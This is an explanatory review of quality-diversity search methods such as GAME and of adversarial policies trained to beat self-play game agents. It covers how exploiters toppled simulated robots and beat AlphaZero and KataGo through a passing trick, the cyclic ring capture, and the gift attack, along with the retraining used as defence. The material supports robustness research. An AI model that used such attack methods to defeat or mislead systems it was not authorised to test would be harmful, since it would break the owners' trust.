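Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME, the method that Anne and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by comparing solutions only when they have faced the same opponent. It calls the two sides red and blue:

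1. Generate a set of random blue policies and freeze them as opponents.
2. Give each frozen opponent its own archive. Pick one of the opponents, make a new red policy by altering elites from any of the archives, play the game, and update that opponent's archive in much the same way as MAP-Elites does. Repeat until the budget for this generation is used up.
3. Choose a varied set of red elites to be the next frozen opponents.
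4. Play a tournament between the new red set and the old blue set. The results provide the first entries for the next archives.
5. Switch sides and return to step 2, now searching for blue policies.

Whereas PSRO trains one response to a mixture of opponents, GAME looks for many different responses to each opponent separately.

### Describing behaviour from video

GAME can describe behaviour without anyone choosing what to measure. It records a video of each game and passes a few frames through CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Similar-looking images tend to get similar lists, so GAME can compare two games by comparing their lists. In Parabellum, a battle game between two armies of 160 units, each list had 2,560 numbers.

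GAME fixes the number of cells and moves them as it finds new behaviour, because a regular grid over 2,560 dimensions would have far too many cells, even with only two ranges per dimension. Each cell has a centre, and a solution belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. If a new behaviour is further from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it becomes a new centre and replaces one of that pair.

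Anne and colleagues compared this video descriptor in Parabellum with two alternatives. One used the positions of the units at four moments, and the other used two hand-picked measurements, the armies' remaining health and the length of the battle. The search found more varied play with the video descriptor, but this is weak evidence because they measured variety with the same descriptor, after reducing it to two dimensions that kept only about a third of the variation. The strength of the best solutions is a fairer test because it depends only on who wins. The video descriptor did significantly better than both alternatives on that test too.

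### Stronger solutions but lower coverage

Anne and colleagues also compared GAME with one-sided searches that used the same number of evaluations. In Wrestling, two soft robots push each other away from the centre of an arena, and the search designs their bodies. In Hearthbreaker, a simulator of the card game Hearthstone, the search builds decks of 30 cards.

| Game | Coverage, one-sided search | Coverage, GAME | Strength of the best solutions |
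|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestling | 42.5% | 38.8% | GAME's were stronger |
| Hearthbreaker, average of ten searches | 67% | 33% | GAME's were stronger in seven comparisons, with no significant difference in three |

The one-sided search in Wrestling used random opponents, most of them slow. A robot scores by being closer to the centre than its opponent, so once it is faster than a slow opponent, gaining more speed brings little or no reward. GAME's opponents improved, so its robots had to become faster too.

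GAME's coverage was lower mostly because it split its search among many opponents. In Hearthbreaker, the one-sided search had 1,000 cells for decks that beat one starting deck. GAME had to divide its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, which left 20 for each, and many of those cells held similar decks. The test also measured coverage against the starting deck, which only the one-sided search had trained against. GAME's best decks still did about as well against that deck as the one-sided search's did. With a fixed number of cells, a search that covers more opponents maps each one's weaknesses in less detail.

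### Six measures for a set of policies

Coverage and the best score are not very informative when a high score may come from playing a weak opponent. In their 2026 paper, Anne and colleagues therefore put the final policies from every method they compare into one tournament. Let R be the set of policies that one method found for one side, and B the set of all opposing policies from all the methods. Policy r scores f(r, b) against opponent b, and a score above 0.5 is a win.

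| Measure | What it asks about R | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Does a policy in it beat most opponents? | max over r of the share of B with f(r, b) > 0.5 |
| Elo score | Does a policy in it beat strong opponents? | max over r of r's percentile in the Elo ratings |
| Robustness | Does it contain a policy without weaknesses? | max over r of (min over b of f(r, b)) |
| Coverage | Do its policies pose different challenges? | number of clusters that R reaches ÷ number of policies in R |
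| Expertise | Does it contain an answer to every opponent? | min over b of (max over r of f(r, b)) |
| AQD score | How many opponents does it take to beat them all? | size of the smallest part of B in which every r meets an opponent that holds it below 0.5 |

AQD stands for adversarial quality diversity. The clusters for coverage are based on how well each policy does against different opponents. For each policy, the opponents are ranked by how well it does against them, and policies with similar rankings go into the same cluster, regardless of how their games look.

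Robustness and expertise use the same two operations in opposite orders. Robustness fixes one policy and then lets the worst opponent turn up. Expertise fixes the opponent first and then lets the player choose the best answer to it. The difference is easy to see if R contains Paper, Scissors and Well, and B contains all four moves, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well | Worst result |
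|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Well** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Best answer in the set** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The highest number in the last column is 0, so the set's robustness is 0. The lowest number in the bottom row is 1, so its expertise is 1, the highest possible. For every move, the set has a policy that beats it, but each policy loses every round to some opponent. The set's AQD score is 3, because no move beats more than one of the three policies.

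The equal mixture of the three moves scores 2/3 against Rock and 0.5 against everything else. Adding it to the set raises robustness to 0.5 and leaves expertise at 1. A set that contained only the mixture would score 0.5 on both measures. In a symmetric game, a robustness of 0.5 on this scale means zero exploitability, provided that B includes a best response.

Expertise is never lower than robustness, because a player can always answer with the most robust policy. The gap between them is the value of knowing the opponent in advance. A player without that knowledge can choose from the set at random, and the best mixture guarantees an average between the two measures, which is 0.5 in the example.

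### Cats, mice and Pong

Anne and colleagues used the six measures to test different ways of choosing GAME's next opponents. The original method groups elites by how their games look and picks the best from each group. The most successful new method, Ranking, first plays every elite against all the current frozen opponents. It then groups elites that do well and badly against the same opponents, and picks the one in each group with the highest average score. They also tested random choice and Pareto, which treats each opponent as a separate goal and looks for elites with different trade-offs among those goals.

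The policies were small neural networks for three games:

- In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball that speeds up after every hit. The score is the player's share of the points, or 0.5 if nobody scores.
- In Cat-and-mouse, the cat is twice as fast as the mouse but can turn only in wide curves. It has five seconds to catch the mouse, and scores more the sooner it does.
- In Pursuers-and-evaders, two pursuers have five seconds to catch two equally fast evaders in a closed arena with an obstacle in the middle.

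Each method had 1.5 million evaluations per run, including the extra games that Ranking and Pareto need to choose opponents. The table gives the median of 20 runs, with the original method first and Ranking second.

| Side | Win rate | Robustness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 54% → 60% | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Pong, right | 58% → 64% | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Cat | 42% → 57% | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
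| Mouse | 85% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| Pursuers | 38% → 48% | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.49 → 0.58 |
| Evaders | 91% → 92% | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.56 → 0.76 |

The cats improved the most. With the original method, at least one mouse in the tournament escaped all 50 cats in the set. With Ranking, for every mouse, the set included a cat that caught it. By the scoring rule, an expertise of 0.81 means that the best cat against the hardest mouse caught it in about 1.9 seconds. But robustness rose only to 0.40, which is still below a win, so every cat failed to catch at least one mouse. Each cat lost to at least one of the same two mice.

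In Pong, all four methods had a robustness of 0.00, meaning that every policy lost every point to at least one opponent. An expertise of 0.50 means that each set of policies could at least draw with every opponent, but there were some it could not beat. The zeros look worse than they are, because a player who loses 1–0 gets the same 0.00 as one who loses 20–0. Anne and colleagues therefore advise against using robustness when points are this rare. Still, Pong treats both sides alike, so an equilibrium policy, possibly a random mixture, would average at least 0.5 against any opponent, and none of the methods found a single policy close to that.

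Choosing opponents by how their games looked was no better than choosing them at random. How one game looks is evidently a poor predictor of how a policy will do against other opponents. Covering more clusters did not produce more answers either. On the left side in Pong, the original method covered 54% of the clusters and Ranking covered 40%, but Ranking won more games and had the same expertise.

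### From a map to a safe policy

Finding more ways to win did not produce a policy that was safe by itself. Anne and colleagues describe expertise as what a player could achieve by predicting the opponent or recognising it quickly. Ranking raised the evaders' expertise from 0.56 to 0.76, but their robustness stayed at about 0.12. For a cat with less than two seconds to spare, recognising the mouse's strategy in time may be the harder problem.

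A player could also choose among the policies at random, with probabilities calculated from the tournament results as in PSRO. Anne and colleagues did not test such mixtures, so their robustness figures may understate how safely someone could play with the whole set. GAME also ranks elites by their average result and keeps whatever does best against one opponent in its archives. It never selects policies by their worst result, so low robustness is unsurprising. The tournament included no self-play policy, so the results don't show whether self-play would have done better.

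For someone defending a system, though, expertise may be the more useful measure. A set of cats that together can catch every known mouse is a good test for a new mouse, even if no single cat is reliable.

### What "all" can mean

The tournament measures depend on which opponents the search has found. When Anne and colleagues added policies from a fifth version of GAME, the median expertise of Ranking's pursuers fell from 0.58 to 0.50 because the same pursuers could not respond well to some of the new evaders. The cat's expertise stayed at 0.81. Adding opponents can lower the robustness and expertise of a fixed set of policies but cannot raise them, so the published figures are upper limits.

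A list of strategies can also be incomplete because of the descriptor. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, point out that hand-made descriptors limit a search to the kinds of variety their designers thought of. Fuchs and colleagues ran into this problem in NHL 26. Their program recorded only shots, so at first it failed to add goals scored without a shot to the list of known strategies. The rule also compared each new goal with an earlier attacker's average position. One attacker shot from two places, and about a third of its shots were more than two metres from its average, so later attackers could still earn a reward for copying those shots.

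Learned descriptors reduce the problem. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) had a program learn its descriptor from robots' raw sensor data, and the program found behaviour that was new in more respects than programs with hand-made descriptors did. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis start from a record of how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there. In a fully visible environment with fixed rules, this record identifies the policy completely. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so they have to compress the record to a few numbers, and policies whose differences are lost in the compression can end up in the same cell. In a game, the record would also change with the opponent.

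A search cannot find a strategy outside its search space, whichever descriptor it uses. GAME's Hearthbreaker decks contained at least 26 minion cards out of 30, although minions make up only 65% of the available cards. Anne and colleagues attribute this to the simple program that played the decks, which could not use cards in combination. A deck built around combinations may be excellent when a good player uses it, but this search would have discarded it.

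The results also depend on how long the search runs. In NHL 26, each of the first ten rounds found a usable strategy, but only nine of the next 20 did, and the whole run took 48 hours. This suggests that the search was running out of strategies it could find, though others may have remained. A second run started from another random point, and each run found one strategy that the other missed. For this reason, Fuchs and colleagues warn that a repair has not necessarily worked just because the exploit doesn't reappear in a new search. Testers still have to try the old exploit by hand.

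An empty cell is similarly hard to interpret. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. In a map of attacks, an empty cell could therefore mean that the system is safe there or that the search missed an attack that works. A filled cell can also mislead, because it keeps only one of possibly many attacks, and a defence against that one may not stop the others.

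### Whether AlphaStar already searched for variety

The contrast between self-play and quality diversity is less clear for AlphaStar. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius classify the January 2019 version as a quality-diversity algorithm because it deliberately encouraged variety and its agents' special goals acted as behaviour descriptors. They also describe self-play as a form of competitive coevolution, in which the solutions in a population change in response to one another.

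The two kinds of method can overlap, since a league that trains one strong player may need a varied population along the way, but their aims still differ. AlphaStar used variety to make its final player harder to exploit. Its league added copies of agents whether or not they did anything new, so the number of copies does not measure how many different ways there were to beat AlphaStar.

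## Can policies trained by self-play be beaten cheaply?

People who trust self-play and people who want opponents trained to expose flaws disagree first about how close self-play programs come to being unbeatable. Match results can't settle this, but research on games has often relied on them, as Timbers and colleagues complain in the published version of their exploitability study.

### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

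A more demanding test is to freeze the policy (the "victim") and train a second policy (the "exploiter") to beat it. Because the victim no longer changes, training the exploiter is a one-player problem.

The exploiter's average score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In a symmetric game without draws, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, an exploiter that wins a fraction p of its games has an average score of 2p − 1. If it wins 75% of them, for example, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5.

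An exploiter that loses proves much less, because it may have trained too briefly or never completed a long plan that would have worked.

A policy can lose simply because its opponent is better, as OpenAI Five did to Rerun, so a loss doesn't prove that the policy has a peculiar flaw. An adversarial policy is more surprising because this kind of exploiter wins by provoking blunders, though it may play badly against other opponents.

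### Robots that win lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such exploiters against simulated two-legged robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each exploiter started from random weights and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The exploiter could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

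The normal blocker, trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

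| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but makes it do much worse against the adversary, so the adversary must win through what the runner sees. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone isn't enough. The adversary had to find particular positions that disrupt the runner's network.

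The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence what the victim sees. But four-legged robots may instead be harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

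The 86% win rate proves that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium, because one side gained a great deal by changing only its own policy. It doesn't directly limit how exploitable the runner is, because You Shall Not Pass is not symmetric and might favour blockers. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's wins to about 10%, but a new adversary then beat the runner by tripping it.

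These robots did not play at champion level, so a defender of self-play could argue that they needed more training. Go programs were a harder test.

### AlphaZero with 800 visits

Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero that DeepMind had trained the same way as the original. They write that an earlier method for estimating exploitability relied on rules of thumb specific to poker. They replaced these with reinforcement learning and search, which can be used in many games. The exploiter trained much as AlphaZero does, except that its search used the victim itself to choose the victim's moves. It first faced a victim that searched little, then one that searched more.

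In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report that the exploiter won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, so the victim's exploitability was at least about 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. Nobody had tested this copy of AlphaZero against people, so they estimated its strength from chains of comparisons with other programs. With 800 visits, they estimated that it played somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. A stronger program with more search might still resist the attack.

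### KataGo and the passing trick

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It had trained on about 57 million self-play games, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. They estimate that it surpasses the best humans when it searches more than 128 positions per move.

Readers need only a few rules of Go to follow the attacks. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is dead if it is still on the board but its owner can no longer save it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these tests, players score the points their stones occupy,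 plus any empty areas that border only their own stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so draws are impossible.

The first adversary took 20 processor-days to train, or 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, using a strategy that has little to do with playing Go well. The adversary fenced off one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, scattered a few stones there and passed. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. The large empty areas bordered stones of both colours, so they counted for neither side, and the adversary won on the points from its corner.

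*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit. Two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, leaving KataGo the clear winner. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, its network receives the rules as input, and they had switched off its options for human-style scoring.

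The flaw was real, since KataGo lost the game it was trained and set to play, but it was shallow. The adversary could no longer win once KataGo used 32 or more visits. It also lost all 1,000 test games after a simple patch forbade KataGo to pass while it still had moves outside its secure territory.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program. It started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to the strongest network with increasing amounts of search.

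The adversary chose its moves with a modified tree search. In ordinary self-play, one network supplies the likely moves for both sides. The adversary's search instead used the victim's network for the victim's moves, so it could exploit the victim's mistakes. Suppose a move loses to one reply and wins against all the others. A search that assumes the best reply rejects the move. If KataGo's network chooses that reply only one time in twenty, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's search values the move at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the adversary plays it.

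The new adversary won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. Wang and colleagues analysed one game in which the adversary had White and KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had Black:

- **Moves 1 to 19.** The adversary plays poor opening moves. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **Move 20.** The adversary starts a small, square group in one quarter of the board that looks dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre.
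- **Move 74.** It begins to use the apparently dead stones as the core of a trap. KataGo's stones around them join up into a ring, and over the next hundred moves the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
- **Just before move 189.** KataGo can still save the ring, and would then win by a huge margin. Someone who has played for only a few months might find the right move, but KataGo plays elsewhere.
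- **Move 189.** The adversary closes the trap. Play goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way back.

In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The attack needs room for a ring, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

The adversary used 600 visits throughout. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

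| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Lower limit on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

With only 50 games, chance could move the last two win rates by about ten points either way, but the adversary would still win more than half the games. The network dates from 2022, before KataGo's developers began training it on such positions.

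The training record also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. After 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat the patched KataGo without search, but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. By the end of training, at 545 million steps, the adversary was winning 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. A team that had stopped at 220 million steps might have wrongly concluded that search made KataGo safe.

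How little effort the attack took depends on the measure. Training the adversary took about 2,200 processor-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, although an earlier version that used 7.6% won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. Much of the computing went into KataGo's search during those games, so its strength added to the total. Once the adversary had found the attack, other people could use it without any further computing.

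### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still modeled its opponents' moves on KataGo's.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. The attacker places a group that KataGo will surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and makes sure of capturing it before the program reacts. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the Go server KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. Pelrine also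 beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each.

In one game Pelrine gave the KGS program nine stones, meaning nine free moves at the start, and still won. A professional with that advantage would beat any opponent virtually every time. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the adversary is unlikely to have just found a lucky sequence of moves that works against one network.

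### Why beginners beat the adversary

The adversary that beat KataGo loses to beginners. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search predicted people's moves as if they played like KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

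So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. This cycle is possible because the adversary relies on one trap and gives up most of the board to build it, so an opponent who rescues the ring wins easily. A novice who sees that the ring is in danger can do this, while KataGo overlooks the danger. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and the margins are large whichever side wins. The adversary won eight games by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

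A weak player can even be safer than a strong one by accident. The finished attack worked far less well against a very early version of KataGo than against later ones. Wang and colleagues, who studied a forerunner of the attack, suggest that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group, even though it was no better at recognizing the danger.

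Circles have to narrow near an equilibrium, so a circle this wide means that KataGo was not near one, even though no human could match it in normal play. The spinning-top picture may still be right about Go, with KataGo further from the tip than its rating suggested.

### Why self-play never met the ring

Large rings of stones are rare in ordinary Go, and neither side in KataGo's self-play had a reason to build one and attack it. Both sides used the same network, so when it wrongly rated a ring as safe, neither tested that rating.

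Finding the attack by chance would also have been hard, because the player has to accept a bad position early and work towards a capture more than a hundred moves later. Most of the moves look bad until the ring is nearly captured, so training would rarely reinforce them.

The adversary avoided both problems. Its opponent ignored the danger, so partial versions of the idea won games. Early in training, it beat the weakest versions of KataGo with simple captures they had overlooked. By 220 million steps, it was luring stronger versions into building large groups with few liberties, only some of which were rings. It relied mainly on rings from about 270 million steps, and later learned to set traps that took longer to close. Because it trained against a series of weaker victims, it could win some games at each stage of learning a plan that otherwise works only when complete.

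### Two kinds of human win in 2026

Two reports from 2026 could both be read as news of a human beating a Go program, but only one concerns an exploit. In July, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the next two to take the series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but people had already won games against it with the cyclic attack.

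Shin won by playing ordinary, careful Go, with a head start of two stones. Shin also had more time, with five hours plus a final countdown of 30 seconds, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the deciding game about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin avoided complicated fights, secured territory and won by 11.5 points.

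So KataGo made up about seven points over the game, although Shin may have given some of them away for safety. The win is still impressive, since KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap. But we can't infer from the win whether KataGo is exploitable in an even game, because a player with a large enough head start can beat even a perfect opponent.

三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by playing dumb. He said the human plays chaotic moves, which the program follows passively until it collapses, and that this works even when the human gives the program a nine-stone handicap. He also claimed that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the weakness.

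This was only a remark, and it probably describes the known exploit rather than giving independent evidence of a new one. The description resembles the cyclic attack, down to the nine stones, and Ke Jie credited people who had set weak programs against strong ones. The claim about AlphaGo is a guess. Still, the handicaps show how much the two kinds of win differ. The best player in the world took a two-stone handicap to win by ordinary play, while an amateur who knew the exploit could give the program nine stones.

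### Games with known answers

Go is too large for perfect play to be calculated, so researchers can only look for mistakes. In a solved game, they can check every move against perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) does this for AlphaZero-style training in Connect Four and Chomp.

Chomp is played on a rectangular chocolate bar whose bottom-left square is poisoned. Players take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

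Every Chomp position has a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. The position with only the poisoned square left has the number 0. A player who must move from a position numbered 0 loses against perfect play, so the right strategy is to leave the opponent in a position numbered 0.

On a two-by-two bar, for example, the first player should eat only the top-right square, which leaves an L of three squares. Either safe reply leaves two squares in a line, and the first player wins by eating the one that isn't poisoned. The line has the number 1, so the L has the number 0.

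Kong and colleagues found that ordinary AlphaZero training produced strong but imperfect play in both games. In Chomp, the program didn't always leave its opponent a losing position (a 0), and each failure let a perfect opponent win. In Connect Four, it strayed from the best line of play.

They then added the known correct moves to the training. The program now played full games of Chomp without error on a 10 by 11 board and almost without error on a 9 by 10 board. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake later but still made mistakes. So the network could play perfectly on the larger Chomp board, at least in the positions that came up, but self-play alone had not taught it to. The study doesn't show how easily an ordinary opponent could exploit the errors. Chomp may also be unusually hard for a neural network, because one square can change who is winning.

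### How defenders of self-play can reply

One reply is that the attacks work best against programs that search too little. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 72% as KataGo's search grew, and with unlimited search KataGo would play perfectly. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 search visits and returned to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them.

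But after training against victims that searched more, the adversary set traps that took longer to close. The average gap between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, it chose a losing move in all five. More search makes the attack harder, but it isn't a practical defense, because even 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

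The complaint about unusual rules applies to the passing trick but not to the cyclic attack. In the cyclic attack, the adversary captures the ring of stones on the board before scoring begins, and Pelrine won with it under normal conditions on a public server.

None of these programs trained in the way the convergence theorems require. KataGo did not compute exact best responses or play an average of all its past policies, so its defeat doesn't contradict Robinson's theorem. But nobody has carried out that method in full on a game as large as Go, and partial versions have also failed. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against random old versions of their opponents, which resembles fictitious play, and still lost to an adversary that lay on the floor. Gleave and colleagues suggest that self-play can settle on policies that neither side can improve with a small change,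 while an adversary trained from scratch may find a very different strategy that works better.

Defenders can also say that Go may be a special case, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. The results with simulated robots and the errors in Chomp are evidence against this, but neither case involved a program as strong as KataGo.

It is settled that KataGo, as it stood in 2022, was superhuman but far from unbeatable. It is still unclear whether self-play can do better when it follows the theory more closely. To find out, researchers would have to train a strong program with averaging or a moving reference, freeze it, and attack it with increasing amounts of computing from many random starting points. If successful attacks still needed only a small fraction of the computing used for training, self-play would still be falling short. If attackers kept failing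 even with as much computing as the victim's training used, that would be evidence of robustness, provided the same attackers could find the known errors in solved games such as Connect Four.

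## What causes the weakness in Go programs, and can it be removed?

KataGo loses large rings of stones that a beginner would save. The cause could be self-play, the type of neural network, or a shortage of such rings in the training games. The repair depends on the cause, and might be to train against different opponents, use a different network, or add more examples of rings.

More than one explanation may be right. Self-play could explain why rings are so rare in training, and the network's design could explain why it handles rare shapes badly.

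### A counting rule that fails on rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the most detailed explanation in an online discussion in early 2023. KataGo used a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network calculates new values for every point on the board, mainly from the values at that point and the points next to it. Most information therefore moves one point per layer and takes many layers to cross the board.

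Wu thinks such a network learns to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a total of three arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to the west. Totals also travel from west to east, and adding up the totals from both directions at any stone gives the liberties of the whole group.

This works for a line of stones, or a group with branches, because information about each liberty reaches a stone by only one route. In a ring, information about the same liberty arrives from both sides and may then go around again, so the network could count 12 or 18 liberties when the ring has only 6. Suppose the enemy group inside the ring has 8 liberties, and the first group to run out will die. The ring is losing, but the network's count puts it well ahead.

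Wu supported the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the mistake went away. Whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside made no difference. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake, but weaker evidence for the counting rule, since other rules could also fail on rings. KataGo's network is also not purely local, because it has a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board in a single layer, but that summary may not show which liberties belong to which group.

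The explanation also depends on rings being rare. Wu estimates that large rings in danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. A simple counting rule works in the rest, so training gives little reward for learning a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce examples together were the main cause.

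In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another shortcut that fails on ring-shaped groups. An eye is an empty space inside a group, and a group with two real eyes cannot be captured. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it and call it false if the opponent holds two or more of them. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false by this test. People also misjudge this shape, the two-headed dragon, at first, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

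Others attribute the weakness more to self-play. One of the researchers behind the original attack said in the 2023 discussion that some specialists consider the failure of plain self-play standard knowledge. Another participant replied to Wu and the researchers that both causes could work together. If a network can't recognise rings in general, it may learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget how to avoid the first kind while learning to avoid the second. If so, a network that trains against one ring attack after another should keep losing to the old ones.

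### Starting games from ring positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to add examples of the attack to the training games, which KataGo's developers had already begun doing. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. After Go players online found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

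The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but adversaries started winning again after researchers trained them further against these networks. The last column of the table compares the total computing used to train each adversary, including its earlier versions, with the computing used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Adversary's method | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing |
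|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack works without a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. A human player would connect the two stones instead of giving them away.

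Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it learned to build rings. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but 512 visits is well above the 64 at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. Training on rings probably didn't create the flaw, because KataGo's developer found that older networks misevaluate the same positions.

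The gift attack shows that a better way of counting liberties in rings would not be enough to make KataGo robust. The network already had the necessary information, since one of its inputs marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training games. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attack's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won with a larger, oblong ring. Its training started from the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and took only 293 more processor-days, about 0.7% of the computing used to train the network it beat.

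KataGo did become harder to beat. At 65,536 visits, the 56% win rate means exploitability is at least 0.12, whereas the original adversary still won 72% of its games against the 2022 network with 10 million visits. A strong human player could also carry out the new attacks without a computer's help.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

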